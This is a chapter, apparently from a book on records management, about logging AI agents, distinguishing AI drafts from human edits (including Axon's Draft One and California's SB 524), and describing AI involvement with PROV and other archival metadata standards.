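In the examples so far, each call has produced text for someone to read on a screen. An *agent* is an AI system in which the model repeatedly chooses a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office types one sentence asking an agent to process a claim. The agent opens the file, hands the income calculation to a second agent (a sub-agent), enters a refusal in the case system and sends the letter. The two agents may make thirty model calls between them.

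Each of the thirty entries also needs an ID for the whole run and the ID of the step that led to it, to show how the calls fit together. An investigator could then trace the £1,740 to the sub-agent, and from there to the handoff, where the first agent might have passed on the three totals without mentioning the bonus. The sub-agent's own transcript would not reveal the omission, because its arithmetic would be correct for the figures it received.

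*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a record called "decision–action lineage", which traces an action from the source data to its effects. The record has a minimum set of fields for each stage and one entry for every handoff between agents. The book also distinguishes a model's output from the agent's decision and the agent's action, which matters when an action fails. For example, the model may write "refuse" and the agent may try to enter the refusal, but if the case system rejects the update because a colleague has the file open, the claim is still undecided. The log of a tool call therefore needs to include the result as well as the request.

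A list of steps doesn't explain why the agent took them. Alnasir (2026) makes this point in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* about research software in which a model chooses what to run next. To explain why the system took one action rather than another, the record needs the model version, the input at that moment, the rule or threshold that turned the model's output into a choice, and the resulting branch. Such a record works well if the software refuses every claim that scores above a fixed number. But a language model may have no such threshold. If it writes "refuse" where it could have written "ask for another payslip", the log can show only the input and the output.

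Logs should also include permissions and approvals. Elastic's fields for agents that customers build in ChatGPT include the run's ID, the person or schedule that started it, calls to outside services and the approval policy for each service. In one sample event, a "Sales Ops Agent" is published with user approvals set to "never" and read-only access to Salesforce, a customer database. An investigator could infer that the agent was allowed to read customer records through that connection without asking anyone, but not to change them. But an administrator may have changed the settings since, so the investigator also has to match the run to the version of the agent that was live at the time.

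If a person approved a step, the entry should include what that person saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues object to bare approval clicks, and their objection is stronger for agents, because an official might approve "update case HS-20931" without seeing that the update is a refusal.

An agent's memory can bring in text from months earlier. If the agent had saved a note on another claim that "bonuses count as income", that note could have caused the refusal even though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the payslips. Elastic's fields include the path of the memory file that an agent used, but the path shows only where the note was stored, and the note may have changed since. Copilot also saves memories about its users. According to davidrobbins, these are not covered by retention policies or by legal holds, which stop people from destroying evidence. A memory that shaped a conversation may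 therefore be gone by the time an investigator looks for it. Deleting a conversation does not delete memories drawn from it, so an investigator may also find a memory whose source is missing.

OpenTelemetry is extending its format through *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which adds spans for agents to those for model calls, searches and tools. As with prompts, software records what an agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned only if the developer opts in. Automatic logging may also miss tools that developers run from their own code, so OpenTelemetry encourages them to add those entries by hand.

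### Use that leaves no entry

Logging depends on officials using a tool that their organisation controls. OpenAI's compliance log covers only Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so it did not cover the free ChatGPT account that Kingsland's city manager used. In *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), the US Army's chief information officer tells system owners to capture prompts, outputs, iterations and feedback, but they can capture only what passes through their systems.

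Monitoring can catch some use of AI apps that an organisation has not deployed. Microsoft can log these interactions by watching network and browser traffic, but customers have to switch this on and pay by the number of records. The logs won't include use on a caseworker's private phone over a mobile network, so an employer can't work out the rate of unapproved use from them. A staff survey can cover the rest, but only as far as people admit to breaking the rules.

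Other use goes unlogged because nobody thinks of it as using AI. A "Summarise" button in a case-management program may send the file to a model through the software supplier's account. That use would not appear in the office's Copilot or ChatGPT logs, and the office would have to ask the supplier which model ran and what it received. An unrelated setting can also switch off logging. Microsoft states in undated training material that auditing does not cover Copilot in Teams when meeting transcripts are off. A manager who turned off transcripts to protect staff privacy could unintentionally lose the record of AI use.

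Even a well-run log may leave out part of what the model generated. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but providers may withhold it or supply only a summary, and a customer can't log text it never receives. Elastic describes the message text in ChatGPT's log as "displayable" text, and the field can be empty if a message has none. In the housing case, the log might show the payslips and the £1,740 but not the step at which the model counted the bonus. (Whether such reasoning explains an answer is a separate problem.) If the provider supplies a summary, the entry should label it as one so that later readers don't mistake it for the model's original reasoning.

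### The cost of reading the log

The Kingsland export averages about 56 sessions a month. If 10,000 staff each used AI at that rate, they would produce 560,000 sessions a month, or 6.72 million a year.

Storing full log entries costs very little. If a session contains five calls and each entry takes up 40 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 words, a year's log comes to about 1.3 terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, keeping it for a year costs about $400.

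Reading the log costs far more than storing it. At five minutes a session, reading the year's log once would take 560,000 hours, or 350 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each, and would cost $22.4 million at $40 an hour. Even a random 1% sample would take 5,600 hours and cost $224,000, more than 500 times as much as the storage. Lighter use of AI wouldn't change the ratio, because both costs are proportional to the number of sessions. If scanned documents made every entry a hundred times larger, storage would still cost only about $40,000.

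A sample is useful for estimating how often a tool goes wrong. If one session in a thousand contained a wrongly counted bonus, the year's log would contain 6,720 of them, and a 1% sample should turn up about 67. The office would learn that it had a problem, but not who the other 6,650 or so claimants were. To find them it would need software to search the whole log, and people to read whatever the search turned up. Getting the log out for such a search can be a chore in itself. Google limits an ordinary export to 100,000 rows, so a month's sessions would need six exports even if each session produced only one event. (Customers with its security investigation tool can export 30 million rows.)

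A complaint about one decision is much faster to investigate if the log entries contain a case number, because a reviewer can pull the few sessions on that claim and read them within the hour. Copilot's event may identify the open document, and ChatGPT's includes the conversation's title. But neither has a field for the customer's own case number, and Google lists none for Gemini. Unless staff type the number into the prompt or put it in the file name, the reviewer has to search by the caseworker's name and a likely date.

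## Separating human edits from AI text

The log of a model call ends when the draft appears on the official's screen. Editing happens afterwards, often in a different program. An investigator can answer the third audit question, what people changed or checked, only if the editing program kept the necessary records.

### Ways to capture the editing

The simplest method is to keep the model's first output untouched and compare it with the document the office sent. This shows every difference between the two texts, but not who made each change. If the caseworker in the housing example told the model to "make this firmer" and used its second version, the model's new wording would be attributed to the caseworker. The opposite mistake would occur if the caseworker wrote the letter and asked the model only to tidy it, because most of the text attributed to the model would be the caseworker's own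 work. An office can avoid both mistakes by keeping every output and the text given to the model each time.

Word processors can also save dated copies of a document as people work on it. This version history might show that the £140 was in the letter at 10:43 and still there at 10:51. It's weaker evidence of where the words came from, because a paragraph that appears all at once could be from a chatbot, an old template or a colleague's email. The history stays with the file, so if the caseworker writes in Word and pastes the finished letter into the case system, the case system's history begins with a complete letter.

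Tracked changes are more precise, since they mark each insertion and deletion with a name and a time. But someone has to switch tracking on, and offices usually accept the changes before sending a letter, which removes the marks. The name is the logged-in user's, so an edit that a model makes through a caseworker's account may carry the caseworker's name.

Some software labels each stretch of text as typed, pasted or inserted by an AI assistant when it enters the document. Grammarly's Authorship feature works roughly this way. An investigator can use these labels to identify which paragraphs came from a model, but the labels are lost if someone pastes the text into a program that doesn't keep them. They also fail when someone retypes AI text, so an official who reads a chatbot's draft on a phone and types it out will produce a document labelled as human work.

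Keystroke capture records and timestamps every key press, deletion and paste, so an investigator can replay the writing. CoAuthor, a dataset that Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang published in 2022, contains keystroke-level records of 1,445 sessions in which 63 writers worked with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. HaLLMark, which Md Naimul Hoque and colleagues presented in 2024, visualises a writer's exchanges with a model. The 13 creative writers who tested it found that it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership. Participants in both projects worked in the researchers' own editors and had little reason to hide anything, so the results are weak evidence about officials who want to hide their use of AI. Steady typing with few pauses or revisions may be a sign that someone is copying out a chatbot's draft, but they could also be copying out their own handwritten notes.

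None of these methods can record a person reading a sentence and deciding, correctly or not, to leave it alone.

### Counting the words that survive

Here is the housing refusal as the model might have drafted it, in exactly 200 words. Bold type marks what the caseworker took out.

> Dear **Claimant**,
>
> Thank you for your application for the housing supplement, which we received on 2 April 2026. We have checked the three payslips that you sent with it. We are sorry to tell you that you do not qualify for the supplement. To qualify, your income must average less than £1,600 a month over three months. Your payslips show £1,450 for January, £1,450 for February and £2,320 for March. Your income therefore averages £1,740, which is £140 over the limit. **We understand that this news may be disappointing, and we appreciate the time you took to apply.** If your income falls, you can apply again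 at any time. If you think that this decision is wrong, you can ask us to look at it again. You must do this within one month of the date of this letter. Please explain why you disagree, and send us any documents that we have not already seen. A different officer will look at your case and write to you with the result. If you need help with your rent in the meantime, your local advice centre may be able to support you. Please quote your case number if you write.
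>
> Yours sincerely

The caseworker replaced "Claimant" with "Ms Hall" in the AI's 200-word draft and cut the 17-word sentence of sympathy. A word-by-word comparison finds the longest series of words that appears in both versions in the same order. Here that series has 200 − 1 − 17 = 182 words, so 91% of the AI's wording survived. The final letter has 184 words, so AI wording makes up 98.9% of it. An office that publishes a figure for "AI text" should specify which share it means.

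Neither share measures how well anyone reviewed the letter. If the March payslip had contained ordinary wages instead of a bonus, the refusal would have been right, and the same edits would have given the same 91%.

A small edit can matter more than a large one. If a 200-word police report includes the sentence "She said he had not threatened her", deleting "not" leaves 99.5% of the draft in place but turns a denial into an accusation. A heavy rewrite can leave the substance unchanged. The caseworker could replace the letter's two key sentences, the refusal and the £1,740 calculation, with "Unfortunately, we must refuse your claim. At £1,740 a month, you earn £140 too much." This keeps only 4 of the original 25 words in order ("we", "your" and the two figures), or 16%, but Ms Hall still loses the supplement because of the same mistake.

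AI tools can introduce errors that take only a few words to correct. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test in Australia in which a tool's report stated that someone had previously threatened a woman's life, although she said on the body-camera footage that there had been no threats. Correcting this error would leave most of the AI text unchanged, so the survival share (the proportion of AI text kept in the final report) would make the review that caught it look careless.

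### Draft One's disappearing drafts

The tool in that test was Draft One, which the US company Axon sells to police forces along with Tasers and body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and generates a narrative for the officer to edit and approve. Hundreds of US police departments use it. According to Fradella and White, officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of some narratives themselves.

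FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that police officers who testify months or years after an incident typically rely on the reports they wrote soon after it. If a model wrote a sentence in the report, a lawyer will want to know whether the officer remembers the event or only what the report says.

Early users of Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, often had no way to tell an officer's edits from the AI's text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals and reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not store its drafts. Once an officer copied the text into the department's own records system and closed the browser tab, the draft was gone. An Axon product manager had told a public roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches"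 for police and prosecutors.

Axon defends deleting Draft One's drafts by saying that police have long kept only the final, approved report, according to a statement reported in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. That describes the old practice fairly, but it's a poor reason to delete AI drafts. When an officer wrote every draft, deleting them didn't hide who was responsible for a false statement, whereas a deleted Draft One draft may be the only evidence of whether the statement came from the officer or the software.

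Axon's *FAQ* (2025), written two weeks before EFF published, describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises what officers changed. Axon uses the summaries to improve the product. They leave out personal details, so they would be little help to a court trying to trace a particular sentence in a case. Officers' corrections are also useful to departments, but a department that keeps only the final reports can't count them. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a Lafayette officer who had been testing Form One, a newer Axon tool, on its "inaccuracies that I will have to edit".

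Some departments couldn't tell which reports had involved AI. When Politico asked seven agencies in September 2024, their administrators had no technical means of identifying those reports, according to EFF. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, gave EFF the same answer six months later. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports with a keyword search, because it required a line in each one disclosing the use of Draft One. Axon had been keeping its own list, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling with a records request.

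*Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) raises another reason to keep first drafts. Companies that sell both report-writing software and other police equipment have an interest in how reports portray that equipment. Stanley gives no example of a company acting on this incentive. If one did, an auditor with thousands of first drafts could look for a pattern of omissions. Final reports alone would be harder to interpret, since officers might have made the omissions themselves.

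### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on 1 January 2026 and became California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 13663*. It imposes four main duties on police agencies that use AI to write reports:

- **Disclosure**: the report must name every AI program used and state prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- **Signature**: the officer who prepared the report must verify having reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
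- **First draft**: the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail**: for the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video or audio footage went into the report.

The law also provides that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. That seems right, because otherwise a lawyer could confront an officer with an AI-written claim the officer had rejected and deleted.

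The first-draft rule is the most useful of the four because the disclosure is the same whether the model wrote one sentence or the whole report. EFF points out that a judge or defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report to see what the officer changed. But the law doesn't require agencies to keep later drafts, or the audit trail to identify who made each edit. If "no threats" in the first draft became "threats" in the report, the record might not show whether the change came from the officer, a supervisor or a second run of the model.

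LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's summary, says agencies must keep all drafts and record who made changes, but the enacted text requires neither. An earlier version of the California bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, which may explain part of the confusion.

The law applies only to software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or turns an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It may therefore not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot, and it almost certainly would not cover a Copilot search like the one in the West Midlands case.

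EFF had warned that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the bill. Axon responded with a setting to keep first drafts, planned for December 2025. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the setting is off by default, so a California agency has to turn it on. Once it is on, Draft One saves the text as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing, but not the edited versions.

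Agencies can still lose drafts in two ways. An optional setting deletes a draft when the agency deletes the footage it was based on, which would break the California rule if the agency keeps the report longer than the footage. Axon advises agencies in that position to leave the setting off. The software also deletes the original draft if an agency redacts the narrative while partially sealing a case, unless someone has downloaded the draft first.

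The saved draft also doesn't show which details came from the officer. Before generating a narrative, Draft One lets the officer dictate or type extra details, which it works into the text. The audit trail records that the officer supplied details, but the software doesn't store what they were. If the draft states that a driver smelled of alcohol and nobody mentions it on the recording, a reviewer can't tell from the draft whether the officer added that detail or the model made it up. The law doesn't require agencies to keep the officer's additions, although it defines a first draft as one produced "solely by artificial intelligence".

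Finding out who uses Draft One has become easier. The 2026 guide describes a report on its use across a whole department, which EFF could not find a year earlier. In July, Axon (2026) also announced a page that combines events from several of its audit trails.

Other states require less. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compared AI laws that affect the police in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and only California's was specifically about report writing. According to EFF, a separate Utah law, SB 180, requires a disclaimer on AI-written reports and an officer's certification of accuracy. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused police narratives written with AI.

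### Making "reviewed by a human" checkable

Both state laws rely on an officer's word. A signature is useful because it identifies someone who can be questioned and may be punished for lying. But a California State Assembly analysis of SB 524 warned that officers may trust the software too much and review its text less critically, and an officer who does so can still sign in good faith.

Draft One offers police departments three ways to encourage a proper review. None of them proves that one took place.

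Before copying a whole draft or submitting a report, the officer has to type their name under a statement. By default, the officer attests that they have reviewed the report "in detail" and are willing to testify to its accuracy. But in the version for departments that use another company's records system, an officer can copy up to half of the draft in small pieces before having to sign.

Departments can set Draft One to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of highly trained squirrels, and to block the report until the officer removes them. This catches officers who don't read the draft at all, but an officer who skims it will notice the absurd sentences and can still overlook a small error such as an omitted "not".

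The third option requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Axon counts moved words as changed, so moving one 20-word sentence meets the 10% threshold in a 200-word draft. An officer who corrects the only wrong word in that draft hasn't changed enough to submit it. The threshold may also work less well over time. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case Draft One Customized Rules* says the company is adapting the software to each agency's house style to reduce manual edits, so officers will have fewer honest changes to make.

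An office could record better evidence of review, such as the time between the draft's appearance and its approval. This is easy to log and can show that a review did *not* happen. At 240 words a minute, reading the housing letter takes 50 seconds, so an approval after eight seconds would be strong evidence that nobody had read it all. The caseworker's nine minutes are much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the caseworker may have spent them on something else.

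A log of the sources a reviewer opened is more informative. If the caseworker never opened the March payslip, they can't have checked the bonus against it during the review. Access settings can also show that a reviewer couldn't have checked a source. In Axon's evidence system, new user roles can't view footage by default, though their members can still read transcripts and use Draft One if they have permission. An officer with such a role may sign from memory, but can't have checked the draft against the recording in that system.

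Records of corrections and overrides are most useful across many cases. Suppose an office has independently checked a sample of its drafts and found errors in 5%. If a caseworker then approves 200 drafts without correcting anything, about 10 of them should have been wrong. The chance that all 200 were right is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, assuming that errors strike at random. Without the independent check, the same 200 approvals could mean either a careless reviewer or an excellent tool. (How far people generally follow AI advice is a separate question.)

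The best evidence of human review may be a small piece of work that the reviewer leaves behind, because an auditor can check it, unlike the label "Reviewed by a human". *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) applies this idea to systematic reviews, which gather and assess the research on a question. Its guidelines, refined with advice from 21 researchers and information specialists, pair human sign-offs with material that an auditor can inspect. The benefits office could similarly replace the "approve" button with a box that asks for the claimant's average income without one-off payments. A caseworker who calculated it would type £1,450 and see that the refusal was wrong, while one who copied £1,740 from the draft would leave a mistake that an auditor could find in seconds.

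### Is this staff surveillance?

Keystroke capture records how fast people type, when they pause and what they delete, and a manager could use all of it to rank or discipline staff. It could also make the record less reliable. Officials who know that the approved tool tracks their pauses have a reason to use a chatbot on their own phone, which leaves no entry. If their employer judges them by time spent reviewing, they can leave the window open and do something else.

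An office can get most of the useful evidence without anything as intrusive as keystroke capture. It can compare the AI's first output, later outputs and the final text, which are records of the document, without measuring anyone's working day. Logs of sources opened and time taken are more personal, so an office could store them with the case, open them only for a complaint or an audit, and bar managers from using them to set targets. Keystroke capture is hard to justify for ordinary letters, particularly since staff can defeat much of its purpose by retyping AI text.

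Narrow monitoring can still catch serious misuse. By default, Draft One does not draft reports on felonies or incidents that involved an arrest. If the software blocks a request and the officer changes the description of the incident and tries again, a supervisor can see this from a handful of entries in the audit trail, without monitoring anyone's typing.

These records can also protect staff. An officer accused of inventing a threat can point to a saved AI draft in which the threat already appears. The draft doesn't excuse signing the report, but failing to notice a false statement is a much less serious charge than making one up. Without the draft, the officer may have no evidence beyond their own word that the AI introduced the statement.

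## Describing AI involvement in archival metadata

Logs and edit histories are full of codes that make sense only within the system that produced them. In 2026, a benefits office can easily interpret "Caseworker 0417, system prompt version 14". By 2036, it may have replaced its letter-writing tool, staff directory and store of old system prompts, in which case nobody could tell who 0417 was or what version 14 instructed the model to do.

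Archival metadata has to make sense without the systems that a log depends on. To turn a log into metadata, a program or an archivist picks out the entries that led to a record, replaces each code with a name or the full text, and uses a published vocabulary to describe how the items relate. The result goes into a plain text file that stays with the record. The best time to do this is while the tool is still running, because looking up a code takes a few seconds then and may be impossible later.

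### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is the web's standard vocabulary for provenance. W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, sets out its three elements in *PROV-O* (2013). An *entity* is a thing, such as a report, a prompt or a draft. An *activity*, such as drafting, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

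A handful of relations connect them:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity took an entity as input |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another |
| wasRevisionOf | One entity came from another and keeps much of its content |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had responsibility for an activity |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent had responsibility for an entity |
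| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted for another agent, who shares the responsibility |

DCMI, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, lists several formats for PROV descriptions, including XML and a notation designed for people to read. All of the formats are text, so a basic text editor should still open the descriptions in 2036.

### A briefing note in PROV

Suppose a ministry's analyst asks a model to draft a briefing note from two reports on a flood. The analyst edits the draft and the director approves it. Here is the whole history in Turtle, one of PROV's text formats. Each statement links a subject to an object through a relation, a semicolon means that the next line has the same subject, and "a" stands for "is a". (A working file also opens with a few lines that declare where the `prov:`, `rdfs:`, `xsd:` and `ex:` terms come from.)

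```
ex:damage-report a prov:Entity ;
    rdfs:label "Flood damage survey, final, 3 March 2026" .

ex:cost-report a prov:Entity ;
    rdfs:label "Repair cost estimate, final, 20 March 2026" .

ex:prompt a prov:Entity ;
    prov:value "Draft a one-page briefing note from these reports." ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo ex:analyst .

ex:note-v1 a prov:Entity ;
    rdfs:label "Briefing note, model's draft" ;
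    prov:wasGeneratedBy ex:drafting ;
    prov:wasDerivedFrom ex:damage-report, ex:cost-report ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo ex:model-2026-03-02 .

ex:note-v2 a prov:Entity ;
    rdfs:label "Briefing note, edited" ;
    prov:wasGeneratedBy ex:editing ;
    prov:wasRevisionOf ex:note-v1 ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo ex:analyst .

ex:note-v3 a prov:Entity ;
    rdfs:label "Briefing note, approved" ;
    prov:wasGeneratedBy ex:approval ;
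    prov:wasRevisionOf ex:note-v2 ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo ex:director .

ex:drafting a prov:Activity ;
    prov:used ex:prompt, ex:damage-report, ex:cost-report ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith ex:model-2026-03-02, ex:analyst ;
    prov:endedAtTime "2026-04-14T09:12:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .

ex:editing a prov:Activity ;
    prov:used ex:note-v1 ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith ex:analyst ;
    prov:endedAtTime "2026-04-14T09:40:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .

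ex:approval a prov:Activity ;
    prov:used ex:note-v2 ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith ex:director ;
    prov:endedAtTime "2026-04-14T11:05:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .

ex:model-2026-03-02 a prov:SoftwareAgent ;
    rdfs:label "ExampleModel, release of 2 March 2026" ;
    prov:actedOnBehalfOf ex:analyst .

ex:analyst a prov:Person ;
    rdfs:label "A. Osei, policy analyst" ;
    prov:actedOnBehalfOf ex:ministry .

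ex:director a prov:Person ;
    rdfs:label "M. Lind, director of flood policy" ;
    prov:actedOnBehalfOf ex:ministry .

ex:ministry a prov:Organization ;
    rdfs:label "Ministry of the Environment" .
```

If the approved note gives the wrong repair cost, an investigator can work back from version 3 to the cost report to find where the error began. A wrong figure came from the model if it first appears in version 1, and from the analyst if it first appears in version 2. This works only if the ministry has kept the reports and all three versions, because the description only points to them. The term `used` means only that version 2 went into the approval step, and the director may not have read it.

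The line stating that the model acted for the analyst is enough for a single note but not for a shared database. Once forty analysts have used the same model, the database will show that it acted for all forty, but not who was responsible for which draft. PROV has a longer form of the relation that ties it to a specific activity, and a ministry with more than one analyst should use that form.

PROV can also document the description itself. A named set of PROV statements, which W3C calls a "bundle", can have its own author and date. An investigator should check both, since a description written after a complaint is weaker evidence.

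### Finding every record that a model version touched

Suppose the model's supplier announces in 2028 that the release of 2 March 2026 often misread tables of costs. The ministry needs a list of every record that might contain such a mistake. In SPARQL, the standard query language for data of this kind, the search takes a few lines:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?record WHERE {
  ?step   prov:wasAssociatedWith ex:model-2026-03-02 .
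  ?output prov:wasGeneratedBy ?step .
  ?record (prov:wasDerivedFrom|prov:wasRevisionOf|prov:wasQuotedFrom)* ?output .
}
```

The first condition finds the activities that involved that release, and the second finds what those activities produced. The third follows the chain of derivations, revisions and quotations. Its asterisk means "zero or more" steps, so the results also include the model's own draft. For the flood note, the query returns all three versions. It would also return a minister's speech that quoted the note, if somebody had recorded the quotation.

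A single missing link can keep a query from finding the most important record. If the analyst pasted the draft into a new document and no program recorded the connection, the query would find version 1 but nothing after it, including the approved note.

The results show only that a model was involved. A note stays on the list even if the analyst rewrote every sentence, because it still derives from the model's draft. The name of PROV's general relation `wasInfluencedBy` can mislead, because the relation covers any effect on a thing's characteristics, even a model moving one comma in the note. It is not evidence that the model affected the minister's decision.

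### Creator or instrument

In the example, the model, the analyst and the director are all agents. Two archival standards also cover software, but neither treats a model quite as PROV does.

PREMIS is a standard for recording what happens to digital files in an archive's care. It describes objects, events, rights and agents, according to the Library of Congress' *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata, Version 3.0* (2015). *PREMIS without a single right answer* (Melkild, 2026) gives creation, migration, validation and transfer as examples of events. PREMIS therefore suits a model that the archive itself runs. If the model transcribes a recording, for example, the transcription is an event and the model is its agent. The flood note fits less easily because the drafting took place before the archive received the file. The archive could add a creation event with the model as agent,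 but only if the ministry had passed on the details.

The 2015 version of PREMIS added a field for a software agent's version, but the Library of Congress' *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata* lists it as optional. The field that distinguishes people from software is also optional, according to Sistema Bibliotecario della Sapienza's *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata* (2019), an online copy from a university library. An archivist could follow the standard and still record only the name "Copilot", which would be useless for a search like the one above.

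Records in Contexts, the International Council on Archives' (ICA) standard for describing archives, deals more directly with who made a record. Its agents include the *mechanism*, which ICA's *RiC-CM Version 1.0* (2023) defines as a human-made process or system that performs an activity. Its examples include a Mars rover, a web crawler and a chatbot. The definition seems to have been written with older software in mind, since it describes mechanisms as following rules that their designers determined. That description doesn't fit the model in the housing case, because nobody wrote a rule that made it count the bonus as income.

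Under Records in Contexts, a mechanism can be a record's *creator* but not its *author*. A creator is any agent that contributed to the content or helped to produce the record, including scribes, secretaries and printers. Only people, groups and official positions can be authors, and the person who signed the record counts as one. For the flood note, the model would be a creator of the draft, the analyst and the director would be authors of the final text, and the relation "is draft of" would link the draft to the final text.

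This division is sensible because nobody can question a model under oath or discipline it, so the author field should lead to someone who can answer for the record. Leaving the model out altogether would be just as bad as listing it as the author, because the description would then look the same as that of a note the director wrote alone. But the author field has limits as evidence. The humanities grant letters carried Michael McDonald's name, so he would count as their author, although he believed DOGE staff had typed his signature.

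A login is limited evidence of authorship. In an example from ICA's *FAQ — Record or Record Set?*, a protected user ID gives reasonable assurance of who created a British customs declaration. But text generated by a model can also appear under the user's name.

Records in Contexts also lets an archivist mark any relation as certain, uncertain or unknown and record the source for it, a feature that PREMIS and the basic PROV relations lack. An archivist could list Copilot as an "uncertain" creator of the West Midlands report on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans, with the inspector's letter as the source. A future reader would then know that somebody had alleged AI use and on what evidence. The standard is "open-world", meaning that archivists can always add to a description, so a description that lists no mechanism does not prove that people worked without AI.

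### What paradata adds

None of this shows why the analyst used a model or what the ministry had told its staff about checking figures. Archivists call documentation of these matters paradata.

The term "paradata" comes from survey research. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) recounts how, in the late 1990s, the sociologist Mick Couper saw that the keystrokes and cursor movements captured by computerised surveys could help researchers judge the questionnaire itself. Specialists in digital heritage later used the word for notes written deliberately about the decisions behind a computer reconstruction of an old building or object. Such notes might record which walls of a temple stand on excavated foundations and which are guesswork.

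InterPARES Trust AI, a research group that studies AI and archives, brought the term "paradata" into archival work. In *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability*, Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition that covers the procedures and tools people use to create and process information, and the people who carry out those procedures.

Paradata is broader than a technical explanation of a model. The field of explainable AI produces such explanations, which try to show how a model got from its input to its output. For the flood note, one might highlight the passages in the cost report that most affected the draft. Paradata could include that result, along with who chose the tool, how the ministry tested it, what the checking procedure was and whether the analyst had taken the training. An investigator needs those facts to decide whether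 a wrong figure was due to one analyst's lapse or a bad procedure.

Some specialists think the term "paradata" is unnecessary. Mark Mudge, who works on digital heritage, called the line between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference", though he agreed that people should document their process. He has a point, since much paradata fits into PROV. The ministry's checking procedure, for example, could be recorded as a "plan", PROV's term for a set of intended steps. The term is still useful as a reminder to collect material that a log of model calls leaves out.

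The two origins of the term "paradata" help predict which paradata will exist. Survey software produced Couper's keystroke data as a by-product, so recording it took no extra effort. The heritage notes depended on busy people writing them, and in 2012 one of the field's leading advocates reported that such documentation was still "the exception".

Official rules give little guidance on what to record. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) compared AI laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. The texts clearly described activities that imply keeping records, but it could be difficult to tell which documents would be sufficient evidence. For instance, a rule might require human oversight without naming any document that would prove it took place. The paper concludes that archivists will have to learn enough about AI systems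 to identify the relevant material themselves.

### Extensions for prompts, agents and images

Basic PROV has no special terms for prompts or model calls, so the prompt in the flood example is just another entity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), built for scientific work in which AI agents choose the next step, adds separate classes for the AI agent, the tool it runs, the model call, the prompt and the response.

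Souza and colleagues' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. After each layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one, and an agent that calls GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picks among them. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision can spoil every later layer. If the choice at layer 2 looks wrong, one query retrieves the prompt and response behind it, and another finds the later layers that depended on it. They ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

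Programmers need only add a marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model to capture the prompt, the response, the provider, the model's name and settings such as temperature. However, the sample code requests "gpt-4o", and the details that the wrapper collects do not explicitly include the exact model version that produced the response.

*PROV-AGENT* also records the model differently. It treats the AI agent as the PROV agent and the model as something that the call *used*. This is a reasonable choice, but the query for the flood note looks for activities associated with a model, so it would find nothing in data recorded this way. Two departments that both follow PROV can still need different searches unless they agree beforehand on how to record the model.

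*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a stricter system for official decisions. A checking program blocks any AI-written claim from being saved unless it links to the model version, the prompt or template version, the retrieved sources and any human edits. Staff can't forget to add this metadata because the case can't proceed without it. So far the system is a design with worked examples. A claim can also have all the required links and still be false. The £1,740 in the housing case, for example, would link to three payslips whether or not it was correct.

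Photographs have a simpler scheme. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, added four AI fields to its photo standard in 2025, for the prompt, the name of the person who wrote it, the AI system and the system's version. An older field, Digital Source Type, takes its value from a fixed list that distinguishes an image generated by a model from one that merely includes generated parts. The fields travel inside the image file, so they don't depend on a separate database, but anyone with ordinary editing software can change or delete them. (Signed file metadata is an attempt to deal with that problem.)

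### What busy staff will fill in

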